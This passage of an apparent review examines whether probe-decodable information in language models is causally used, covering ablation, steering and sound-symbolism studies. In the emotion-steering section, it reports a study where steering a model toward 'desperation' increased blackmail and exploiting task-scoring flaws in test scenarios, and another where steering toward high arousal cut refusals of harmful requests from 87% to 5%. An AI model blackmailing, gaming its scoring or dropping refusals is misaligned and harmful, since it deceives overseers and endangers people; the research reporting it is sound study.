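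Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Suppose one entry of the final hidden state is 0.01 higher for positive words than for negative ones, and the model adds this entry to its score for the answer "positive". If the scores for the two answers usually differ by about 5, removing the entry would almost never change the answer. A probe could still detect the 0.01 difference, at least after rescaling, and adding 10 to the entry would usually make the model answer "positive".

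### Information that a model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes only what its task requires. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in a network trained on this version, compared with 82.9% in a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

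Much of this information came from the word vectors that training started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy for the same type of network, trained on ordinary data, was only 61%. But networks that started with random vectors still encoded properties they didn't need, at levels above chance.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal as a general test of whether a model uses what a probe can decode. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final hidden states, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of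 the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Words, after removal | Words, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

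A probe could identify the start of a phrase much more accurately than guessing (59%), yet removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing information about parts of speech hurt prediction a lot, and much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal affected word prediction.

The result for dependencies is less clear. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. The results for phrases also depend on the task. In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for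 random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to some extent when it has to guess a word from context. It could also use them in earlier layers, which removing them at the last layer can't detect.

### Three decodable variables in a model that matches brackets

Researchers can more easily test whether a model uses decodable information when they know exactly what a task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Predicting a closing bracket requires identifying the most recent opening bracket that has not been closed, which the researchers call the top of the stack.

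The study tested three variables. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure. Linear methods could decode both moderately well from the hidden states, with correlations between predicted and true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The third variable, the top of the stack, was visible in the model's attention. At a closing bracket, the second layer gave about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket.

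Removing the direction for depth did not affect accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Neither did removing two directions for distance, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the researchers blocked attention to the matching bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link. They conclude that all three variables are decodable but the model depends only on the top of the stack.

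A weakness of this comparison is that the researchers removed directions for two variables but blocked an attention link for the third, the top of the stack. A linear probe identified the top of the stack from the hidden states with 100% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than blocking the link. If the researchers had only removed directions, this variable would have looked much less important, even though the model clearly needs it.

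Depth and distance may also matter earlier in the computation. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys that determine attention, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They removed 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions and report no random control for this test, so some of the drop could come from general damage. The study shows convincingly that the model needs the attention link, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses depth or distance to find the right bracket.

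The researchers also trained four models to make a verb agree with its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth also used the first layer, so it failed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers. A test that blocks one path can therefore miss information that also travels along another.

### Neurons for sounds, names and causes

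Few researchers have used interventions to study the psychological effects that this field borrows from people. An early example is Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, who tested GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, on three tasks:

- **Sound and shape:** Does a made-up word such as *takete* refer to a spiky or a round shape?
- **Sound and gender:** Does a sentence about an unfamiliar name continue with "he" or "she"? English speakers are more likely to take *Pelcra* for a woman's name than *Pelcrad*.
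- **Implicit causality:** After "Gary scared Anna because", people expect a reason that involves Gary. After "Gary feared Anna because", they expect one that involves Anna.

They scored each item by how much the model favoured the expected answer over the alternative, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). They used half of the items to find the feed-forward neurons with the largest contribution, which they calculated for each neuron as

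Σ a · ∂ log(p(expected) / p(alternative)) / ∂a, summing over the items

where a is the neuron's activation. This estimates how much the preference would fall if the activation were zero. They then set the top 5 or top 50 neurons to zero, or doubled their activation, and tested the model on the other half of the items. The table shows the average preference.

| Intervention | Sound and shape | Sound and gender | Implicit causality |
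|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Top 5 set to zero | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Top 50 set to zero | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random 50 set to zero | −0.12 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Top 5 doubled | −0.25 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Top 50 doubled | −0.38 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| Random 50 doubled | −0.15 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The best evidence that a model uses what a probe can decode comes from implicit causality. GPT-2-XL showed a clear preference, with a standard error of about 0.07, and setting 50 of its roughly 300,000 neurons to zero almost eliminated it. The researchers chose those neurons using other items, so the effect can't come only from fitting the choice to the test items. The control, which used 50 random neurons, is weak because such a set will rarely include one that matters for these words. A better control would use neurons that have an equally large effect on some other choice of words.

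The evidence on gender is much weaker. The test had only 16 items, and the model's original preference was not quite significant (p = .053). The neurons might also favour "he" or "she" in general, regardless of how a name sounds. Duan and colleagues could have checked this with familiar names.

On sound and shape, GPT-2-XL showed no significant preference in either half of the items. People assigned round-sounding words to round shapes 83% of the time and spiky-sounding words to round shapes 37% of the time. The starting value of 0.13 in the table is probably a mistake. The reported test statistics fit the two halves only if their averages are reversed, which would make the starting value −0.15. That would also explain why setting random neurons to zero seems to lower the score only on this task.

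The researchers suggest that the model has no specialised neurons for sound and shape because it cannot associate the two. The format of the task may also explain the failure. "Spiky" is more than one token, so the model had to answer "A" or "B", while in the other tasks it only had to continue a sentence. A model as old as GPT-2-XL may associate *takete* with spiky things but be unable to show this by choosing a letter.

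### Steering emotion

Steering studies in 2026 produced large effects on the emotional tone of text. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with online comments labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the average hidden state for neutral comments from the average for comments with that emotion. They then used ridge regression to find two directions in these differences that matched valence and arousal scores. They got the scores by asking the model itself to rate the names of the emotions.

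In Llama 3.1-8B, a word's position along the valence direction correlated with human ratings at 0.71 over 44,728 words. For arousal, the highest correlation was only 0.23. The researchers added these directions to the hidden states at every layer and token while the model responded to 130 emotionally neutral prompts. At the highest strength, 0.45, steering toward positive valence raised the text's valence by 0.75 on a five-point scale, and steering toward negative lowered it by 0.73.

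A separate language model rated the text, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings would be stronger evidence. Strong steering can also produce abnormal output. In their refusal tests, 84% to 94% of responses were abnormal when they steered toward negative valence at a strength of 0.45. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% were abnormal.

The same method changed behaviour that has no obvious connection with emotion. On one set of harmful requests, steering toward high arousal reduced refusals from 87% to 5%, while random directions changed the rate by no more than about three percentage points. The researchers attribute this partly to individual words. If u contains the output weights for a word such as "can't", steering the final hidden state changes that word's score to

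u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

The last term depends only on how u and v are aligned. Steering can therefore make a word more or less likely even if the model never uses v to determine whether to refuse. A valence direction could raise the score for the answer "positive" in the same way, so a successful steering experiment wouldn't show that Llama uses that direction to classify "joy".

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, had people rate the results. They took the weights of a logistic probe that distinguishes joy from anger in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model of the same size as the one Yuan and colleagues studied. They added the resulting direction at three layers while the model responded to the prompt "Write one sentence." In half of the cases, they steered by way of a neutral state instead of directly from one emotion to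 the other, which made little difference for anger and weakened the effect for joy. Three raters who didn't know which sentences belonged to which condition scored 80 sentences from 1 to 10:

| Direction | Sentences | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 40 | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 40 | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The raters agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.94 for valence. But the sentences steered toward anger were mostly garbled. Only about half of their words were recognisable English, and about 40% of those were swear words. The intervention seems to have pushed the model into an abnormal state, so these sentences are weak evidence of how it normally writes an angry one. The study also didn't compare the steered sentences with unsteered ones or with sentences steered in random directions. Llama may write pleasant sentences by default, so it is unclear how much of the 7.29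 was due to steering.

Choi and Weber's experiment supports only the claim that adding these directions changes the emotional tone of the text. They draw a stronger conclusion, that the directions are actively involved in how the model generates emotion.

They also summarise a study in which researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with particular emotions, then averaged its hidden states to get a vector for each emotion. The main direction of variation among these vectors correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in test scenarios and to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, while steering with "calm" made both less likely.

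The vectors also became active in situations where the emotion would be appropriate. This links them to states that arise in normal use, which steering alone cannot do. To show that the model relies on the "desperate" vector when it blackmails without being steered, researchers would also have to remove the vector in those cases and find that blackmail becomes less common.

A model may still use a property when steering fails. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied relations such as "Paris is part of France". They first tested whether the correct parent could be decoded from the hidden state of the smaller concept. Then they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model gave Germany a higher probability. The table shows the success rate for two kinds of concepts.

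| Model | Places, decoding | Places, steering | Organisms, decoding | Organisms, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, decoding worked about equally well in Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, but steering rarely worked in Qwen3 14B. All four models had answered the same questions correctly, so each must have some way of getting from an organism to its category. Sakata and colleagues probably either missed the direction that matters most in Qwen3 14B or intervened too weakly. The method of finding the direction made a large difference in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering succeeded in 56% of cases with their own method, 35% with directions from a linear classifier and 16% with simple averages.

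### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

The gap between 99% and 70.5% on shape suggests that Llama knows more than its answers reveal. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why this doesn't follow from the two accuracies. A model first computes a final hidden state R, then a score S for each possible answer, and finally chooses the answer with the highest score. By the data-processing inequality, the uncertainty that remains about the correct label Z can't fall from one step to the next:

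H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | answer)

A probe on the hidden state can be more accurate than the answers because information is lost between R and S or in the final choice. Their counterexample shows that the choice alone can be responsible. Applied to shape, with 0 for "spiky" and 1 for "round", it looks like this:

| Pseudoword | Label Z | State R | Score for "spiky" | Score for "round" | Answer |
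|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitaki | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | spiky |
| bodubo | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | spiky |

The model always answers "spiky", so with equally many words in each class it is right 50% of the time. A probe on the state is right every time, but so is a classifier that receives only the two scores, because "round" always scores −1 for round words and −2 for spiky ones. The scores therefore contain all the information needed to separate the classes, and the model is wrong only because of a constant bias toward "spiky".

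Llama's answers on shape could have the same problem. If it makes equally many errors in both classes, its 70.5% accuracy corresponds to only about 0.13 bits of information per answer, compared with the 0.92 bits calculated earlier for a probe with 99% accuracy. Researchers can find where the difference arises by training one classifier on the final hidden states and another on the scores for "round" and "spiky", then comparing them on the same held-out words. If both reach 99%, Llama merely has the wrong cut-off. If only the classifier trained on the hidden states does, the two scores barely reflect the distinction.

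Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison with Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public versions from different stages of training. Each prompt paired six names with tasks, added distracting text and asked for one person's task. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a classifier trained on the hidden states identified the right task 14% of the time, and one trained on the scores did so 18% of the time. Their log losses, which also account for the predicted probabilities, were almost identical. The researchers found no sign that the hidden states contained more usable information than the scores. But the classifiers had only 20 training examples per class, so both were weak and could have missed a difference.

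They also tried to correct the errors by steering the model toward the answer a probe had decoded from an intermediate layer. In the fully trained model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while steering with a random vector of the same length corrected 21. Steering toward the true answer, which requires knowing it in advance, corrected 241. The researchers point out that these results don't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction, or explain why it made the errors.

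The output weights can also lag behind the hidden states during training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took the hidden state of an early version of Pythia-1B after "The keys to the cabinet". This state favoured "is" with the model's output weights from that stage, but "are" with the output weights from the end of training. In small models, raising the learning rate for the output weights alone closed the gap sooner. Llama has finished training, so this lag probably doesn't explain its answers, but the Pythia result shows that the same hidden state can lead to a different answer when the output weights change.

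The simplest and most likely explanation for the gap on shape is that the probe could learn the labels from letters alone, while Llama received no labelled examples and had to answer a question about shape. The probe's 99% and Llama's 70.5% may therefore be scores on two different tasks.

Researchers could test this by removing the probe's direction while Llama answers the question about shape, and comparing the effect with that of removing random directions. The probe would need to be linear, because an MLP doesn't provide a single direction to remove. If removing the probe's direction made the answers less consistent with the labels than removing random ones did, Llama would be using something along that direction. Researchers could then repeat the test with a direction learned from words like "spiky" and "round", which is more likely to represent shape.

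### States that matter although a probe finds little in them

A model can also depend on states from which a probe can decode very little. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count simple objects in images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and has one hidden state per patch at each layer. Another state, the CLS token, collects information from the whole image and provides the final answer.

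One experiment used an image with two objects and a copy with one object missing, and replaced the state of the shared object in each image with its state from the other. In the middle layers, this swap made the model answer "two" for the image with one object and "one" for the image with two, even though the shared object itself was the same in both. Linear probes on the states of such objects could not reliably decode the total count at these layers.

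In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the same kind of state with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping that state no longer changed the answer. Probes could decode the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention collects partial information from the objects in the middle layers and combines it in the CLS token. A single object's state could then influence the count without containing the full count. When they transferred one object's state from an image with three objects to an image with only that object, the answer rose from one to two but never to three, which supports this explanation. The objects' later states contain the count too late to affect the answer. The CLS token contains it earlier, but attention can overwrite a swapped state with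 new information from the image.

The study tested only 20 pairs of images and one network. The probes were also linear, so the middle layers may contain the full count in a nonlinear form.

In the valence task, the end of the prompt closely resembles the CLS token, because it also collects information from other positions and provides the answer. A probe there might decode valence at layer 30 even if Llama's answer still depends on information that attention retrieves from the word in later layers. Researchers could check by pairing positive and negative words with the same number of tokens, swapping the hidden states within each pair at one layer and position at a time, and counting how often the answer changes. Unlike a probe's depth profile, this test could show the depth at which the answer stops depending on the hidden states at the word. Swaps at the word should stop changing the answer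 at that depth, and swaps at the end of the prompt should start changing it at around the same depth.

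## What it takes to say that a model represents a property as people do

Yuan and colleagues write that Chinese prompts yield "stronger and more stable valence representations" than Dutch ones, and they say their results offer insight into language models as models of human cognition. Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, to explain behaviour. In their sense, a system succeeds at a task because it represents something correctly and fails because it represents something incorrectly. Saying that a model represents valence as people do is a further claim, and it can mean several things.

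### Three criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns each of three criteria that many philosophers accept into a test on hidden states.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The states carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property well on held-out inputs |
| Use | The model uses this information for its task | Reducing the information, and nothing else, makes the output worse in the expected way |
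| Misrepresentation | A state can be wrong about the property | Moving a wrong state toward the true label improves the output |

Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. The test for use depends on how the later layers read the property, which nobody knows, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Harding suggests using only linear probes and, among those that perform equally well, only the smallest. An intervention should make all of these probes' predictions about the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties unaffected.

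Removing information about a property must change the model's output in the expected way, because general damage to the model can also change its output. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has changed something other than number.

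In Llama, valence in English meets the first criterion from layer 10 onward, if not earlier. Nobody has run the test for use on this model and task, and Yuan and colleagues' MLP probe would not qualify as a substitute because Harding allows only linear probes. If Llama uses valence, removing it should move the answer for "joy" toward an even split between "positive" and "negative".

The third criterion is hard to test in English because Llama misclassified only 5 of 600 words. It misclassified 263 of the pinyin words, but pinyin is ambiguous, so some of these may not be misrepresentations. For example, *qu* is listed as "worm" but can also mean "to go". If Llama's hidden state reflects "to go", a researcher could "correct" its valence and get the listed answer, even though the state may have already represented the valence of "to go" correctly.

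Shape meets the information criterion because the letters of the 648 pseudowords determine their labels. For the same reason, it can't pass the test for use on these words. An intervention would have to remove the distinction between round and spiky while preserving information about the letters, but that information is enough to work out the label. Harding suggests that when two properties can't be separated like this, there may be no fact of the matter about which one the states represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the general problem as explaining why a state represents cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Here the candidates are roundness, voicing and membership in a list of letters.

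Misrepresentation also requires a correct answer, and people's judgments are the only available standard for how round a pseudoword is. If people hear *gobo* as round, for example, moving Llama's state toward the word's label, "spiky", would introduce an error.

Even if we accept the labels, misrepresentation would explain few of Llama's mistakes. Llama gave 191 wrong answers in English, while a probe with 99% accuracy would misclassify only six or seven of the 648 words. If later layers use the states as the probe does, nearly all the wrong answers must arise after the point where the probe is applied.

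*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success on a particular task. It also objects that Harding's verdicts are less general because each applies to only one task. On Harding's account, Llama could represent a word's valence when a prompt asks for it but not when a sentence merely mentions the word. This restriction seems right for probing studies, because a short instruction can greatly change which layer is best for decoding emotion. A claim that a model represents a property in general would need the same result on several tasks.

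### The same dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. A brain scanner records activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and researchers train a classifier to tell from the pattern of activity what a person was looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for the assumption that successful decoding is strong evidence of what the activity represents.

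Defenders of linear decoding point out that a neuron can combine its inputs much as a linear classifier does, so whatever the classifier reads should be available to the brain. Some define an explicitly represented property as one that a linear classifier can read out. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers use any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain ignores.

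The visual system is a good test of decoding because researchers know a lot about it from other methods. Most cells in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, an earlier area. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Failure to decode a property is equally unreliable as evidence that an area doesn't represent it. Recordings from single cells in macaques showed that certain areas strongly represent face identity, but a classifier could not decode it from scans of the same areas.

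Some of these difficulties come from the scanner, since a voxel is too coarse to show the fine structure of the tissue. Language models don't have this problem because researchers can record every entry of a hidden state exactly. They can also change those entries. But in both fields, a classifier can use any information that helps it tell the classes apart, even if that information isn't the property being studied.

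Successful decoding also does not show that a model stores information in the same form as people do. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports decoding the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. Decoding worked because the two systems map systematically onto each other, even though they represent numbers differently. A probe could likewise predict human ratings from hidden states even if the model organises words along different dimensions from people.

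Ritchie and colleagues would accept evidence that linked the decoded patterns to behaviour. In one study, people had to tell shapes apart. Researchers could decode the shape's category from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but they could decode it from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, only when people answered correctly. This suggests that only the later area might drive the answers.

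The published figures allow a rough version of this comparison for Llama. Llama probably answers about 38 of the 130 test pseudowords wrongly. The probe at layer 10 makes about one error on the test set, so it must be right on at least 37 of those 38. The distinction it reads is therefore present whether or not Llama answers correctly, as in the early visual areas.

According to Ritchie and colleagues, a correlation with behaviour still isn't enough, because a brain area can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with what it does use. They prefer studies that predict behaviour from a psychological model. In two such studies, people categorised images faster when the brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of decision-making predicts. For valence, researchers could test whether people also classify words faster when the words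 lie further from a probe's boundary.

### Does probing reveal hidden competence?

He, Nie and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite position in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*. They distinguish a model's performance, which depends on the testing method, from its underlying competence, and propose that probing could provide a "reliable ground truth" for competence. They tested six models with seven or eight billion parameters on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one small respect. For example, they tested grammar with "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", and meaning with "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks".

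They compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** They ask the model which sentence is better, or which word is more likely to come next.
- **Direct measurement:** They check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.
- **Probing:** They train logistic regression on the hidden state of each sentence's last token to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

On syntax, probing scored 97% and prompting 56.1%, with direct measurement in between. All methods gave better results for grammar than for meaning.

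The best argument for their view comes from comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training hardly changed the probing results, but it improved prompted answers about grammar. The base models may therefore have contained the relevant information without being able to express it in the required format. A model that must answer "1" or "2" can easily fail for reasons unrelated to grammar, so a poor answer is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

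The probe was trained on many sentences labelled for acceptability, while the prompted model received none. The probe may therefore have learned the distinction itself, from hidden states that only record which words occurred, so its advantage doesn't show that it measures the model's own competence. The choice of layer can't explain the advantage. He and colleagues argue that the last layer is too specialised for predicting the next word, but in this comparison they used the last layer for the probe too.

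They do include a control for what the probe can learn. They give every sentence a fixed random vector, train the same probe on these vectors and calculate

corrected score = F × (1 + (0.5 − R) / 0.5)

where F is the score on the real hidden states and R the score on the random vectors. If F is 0.95 and R is 0.60, the corrected score is 0.76. But random vectors contain nothing about a new sentence, so R should stay close to 0.5 unless sentences recur in the test set, and then the correction does nothing. It can't detect a probe that relies on particular words, because the random vectors don't reflect the words at all.

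He and colleagues also plotted the differences between the hidden states of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, without a trained probe. From layer 16 of Llama 2 onward, these differences formed separate clusters for syntax, morphology and the interface between syntax and meaning. Different kinds of error therefore change the states in different ways, but this doesn't show that the model has a common signal for "unacceptable", since each kind of error also involves different words.

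The pseudowords show how the inference from probing to competence can fail. If probing measured competence, Llama would have 99% competence in sound symbolism and only 70.5% performance, although the probe may have learned only the letter rule. A fairer test of grammatical competence would train the probe on some kinds of error and test it on others. If the probe recognised kinds of error absent from its training data, much more of the distinction would have to come from the model.

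### Four meanings of "human-like"

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Same average judgments | The model's judgments agree with people's mean ratings |
| Same graded pattern | The model also ranks words within each class as people do, is uncertain where people disagree and makes the same errors |
| Same group differences | Its judgments change with language as judgments differ between speakers |
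| Same process | It uses the same cues in similar steps |

Llama's English answers on valence support the first claim, at least for two broad classes. They provide no evidence for or against the second, because the labels don't distinguish a word rated 6 from one rated 8, and Yuan and colleagues report no strengths of preference. For shape, their data can't test even the first claim, because no people rated the pseudowords.

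Other researchers have asked models for ratings directly, which avoids training a probe. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies in which GPT-4 rated how much English words resemble their meanings. Its ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.575 in the earlier study and 0.537 in the later one, which used a newer version of GPT-4. This agreement is moderate, and how far it could rise depends on how reliable the human ratings are.

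Yes-or-no questions can make a model look more human than it is. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, called pseudowords such as *maluma* round more often than those such as *takete*, as people do. This comparison is sound because it includes both kinds of word, and a high score for one kind alone would mean little. When Tsai and colleagues played recordings to speech models and prompted them in ten languages, MiniCPM-o-4.5 called *bouba* round 90% of the time, but it also called *kiki* round 84% of the time. Qwen3-Omni called the sounds round in 89% of trials when "round" was the first option and in 45% when it was the second.

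Tsai and colleagues therefore also had the models rate 536 spoken pseudowords for roundness and pointedness on seven-point scales. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.47, and three of the eight models showed no significant correlation. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings had a correlation of only 0.39, but it matched *bouba* and *kiki* to the expected shapes every time. People did so in 81% and 62% of cases in the same languages. Gemini's perfect score is therefore less human-like than it looks, and Tsai and colleagues suspect that the model recognised the two famous words.

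A stricter test also weakened earlier evidence from models that connect text with images. *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) tested two versions of CLIP on pairs of images, one rounded and one jagged, and checked which label the model gave the highest probability for each image. A pair counted as a success only if both labels fitted, the same rule Ćwiek and colleagues had used for people. CLIP passed with adjectives such as "sharp" and "curved", but not consistently with pseudowords. Alper and Averbuch-Elor had earlier found an effect in CLIP by comparing pseudowords with adjectives. So CLIP may associate a pseudoword's spelling with words for shapes without reliably applying that association to pictures.

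### The test with Dutch and Chinese speakers

Yuan and colleagues modelled their study on an experiment by Louwerse and Qu (2017), which provides a way to test the third claim. An initial nasal made unfamiliar words seem more negative to Dutch speakers and more positive to Chinese speakers. The explanation, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is that people apply sound patterns from their native language to unfamiliar words.

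A text-only model could plausibly learn this difference, since spelling records initial nasals. But accuracy against English labels can't show whether it has. A model that judged words as Dutch speakers do would call some words negative that English speakers call positive, so a higher score would mean less agreement with Dutch speakers.

The relevant measure is how the effect of a nasal differs between personas:

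E = [P(nasal, Chinese) − P(other, Chinese)] − [P(nasal, Dutch) − P(other, Dutch)]

where P is the share of words that the model calls positive. Suppose the Chinese persona calls 58% of nasal-initial words and 50% of the others positive, while the Dutch persona calls 44% and 50% positive. Then E is 8 − (−6) = 14 percentage points, in the same direction as the human difference. If the Chinese persona simply gives more positive answers to all words, E stays at zero. Researchers should use the same pseudowords for both personas, because a model may know the meanings of real Dutch and Chinese words.

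In Japanese, patterns in the vocabulary can differ from speakers' intuitions. Japanese speakers match *bouba* as expected 89% of the time and *kiki* 95% of the time, according to the figures Tsai and colleagues use. But Japanese has many words in which *p*, usually a spiky sound, goes with roundness, such as *pocha-pocha* ("chubby") and *puyo-puyo* ("fat"). Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite a study that repeated Alper and Averbuch-Elor's test on Japanese models and did not find the expected effect. The models may have followed the patterns in the vocabulary, while people rely on something else. A model's results can therefore differ between languages even if speakers' intuitions don't differ in the same way.

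### Cues and processing

In people, the link between sound and shape depends mainly on acoustics. For pairs of pseudowords, Tsai and colleagues compared the difference in people's ratings with the difference between the recordings on ten acoustic measures. Spectral tilt, the balance of a sound's energy between low and high frequencies, was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.43. For the models, no measure had a correlation above 0.10, and the strongest measure varied from model to model. Even models that receive sound therefore seem to make little use of the cues that people use.

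When the four models that accept images rated shapes without sound, their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.94 to 0.97, so the problem doesn't lie in judging shapes.

Text-only models must learn which sounds suit which meanings in another way. In *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, Loakman, Li and Lin (2024) suggest that they could learn from regularities in spelling and from written discussions of sound. Marklová and colleagues gave GPT-4 a chance to use the second source by asking it to explain which sounds would suit each meaning and then invent words for a fictional language. For "movement", it chose long vowels and flowing consonants and produced *Looana*. Czech and German participants guessed the meanings of such words more accurately than those of real words from distant languages, and models playing the role of participants did even better than people. GPT-4 can produce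 associations that people recognise, but explaining them in advance differs from the quick intuition that experiments with *bouba* and *kiki* measure.

In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of the process in a model's attention. Their data set, LEX-ICON, contains 8,052 words from English, French, Japanese and Korean that imitate sounds or sensations, and 2,930 constructed words. Labels cover up to 25 scales, such as sharp to round and fast to slow. For the real words, four language models assigned labels from dictionary definitions, and the researchers kept only the unanimous ones. For the constructed words, the researchers calculated labels using the average effects of different types of speech sounds in an earlier study of human ratings.

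Four models were given each word as ordinary text, phonetic symbols or audio, and chose between the two ends of each scale. Their average scores for the constructed words were above 0.5, a low threshold, on 13 of 19 scales. The correlation between how easy the scales were for models and for people was highest for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, at 0.579. This correlation measures agreement about which scales are easy, so it doesn't show that the model judges individual words as people do.

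In the same model, they measured how attention between a speech sound and the two possible answers was divided, with 0.5 being an even split. For constructed words in phonetic symbols, the share for the answer that fitted the label averaged 0.523 and tended to rise in later layers. For audio, it was 0.506. Sounds such as *p* and *k* were linked more strongly to "sharp", and *m* and *n* to "round".

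These patterns match the human associations, but the effect is small. Jeong and colleagues also analysed only trials that the model answered correctly, so the fitting answer was always the one the model was about to give. Attention in late layers might reflect that choice instead of the sound that led to it. If attention still favoured the fitting answer on trials that the model answered wrongly, the sound would be the better explanation.

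Tsai and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's output weights to earlier layers. They found that Qwen3-Omni's rating settled only in the last four to six layers, and they conclude that perceptual structure forms only there. But a probe might find that structure much earlier, before the model turns it into an answer.

Reading times offer another way to compare a model's processing with people's without training a probe. Researchers can use the logit lens to get the probability p of each next word at an inner layer and calculate the word's surprisal, −log₂ p. If a layer's surprisal predicts well how long people take to read each word, the layer's predictions resemble people's. But this would only concern predicting words in sentences, and wouldn't show that the model represents valence or shape as people do.

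### When the ratings may be in the training data

Word-rating norms are public, and ANEW dates from 1999. A language model's training data may include the list, or articles that quote it. When the model rates the same words, its agreement with people could partly come from memorized ratings.

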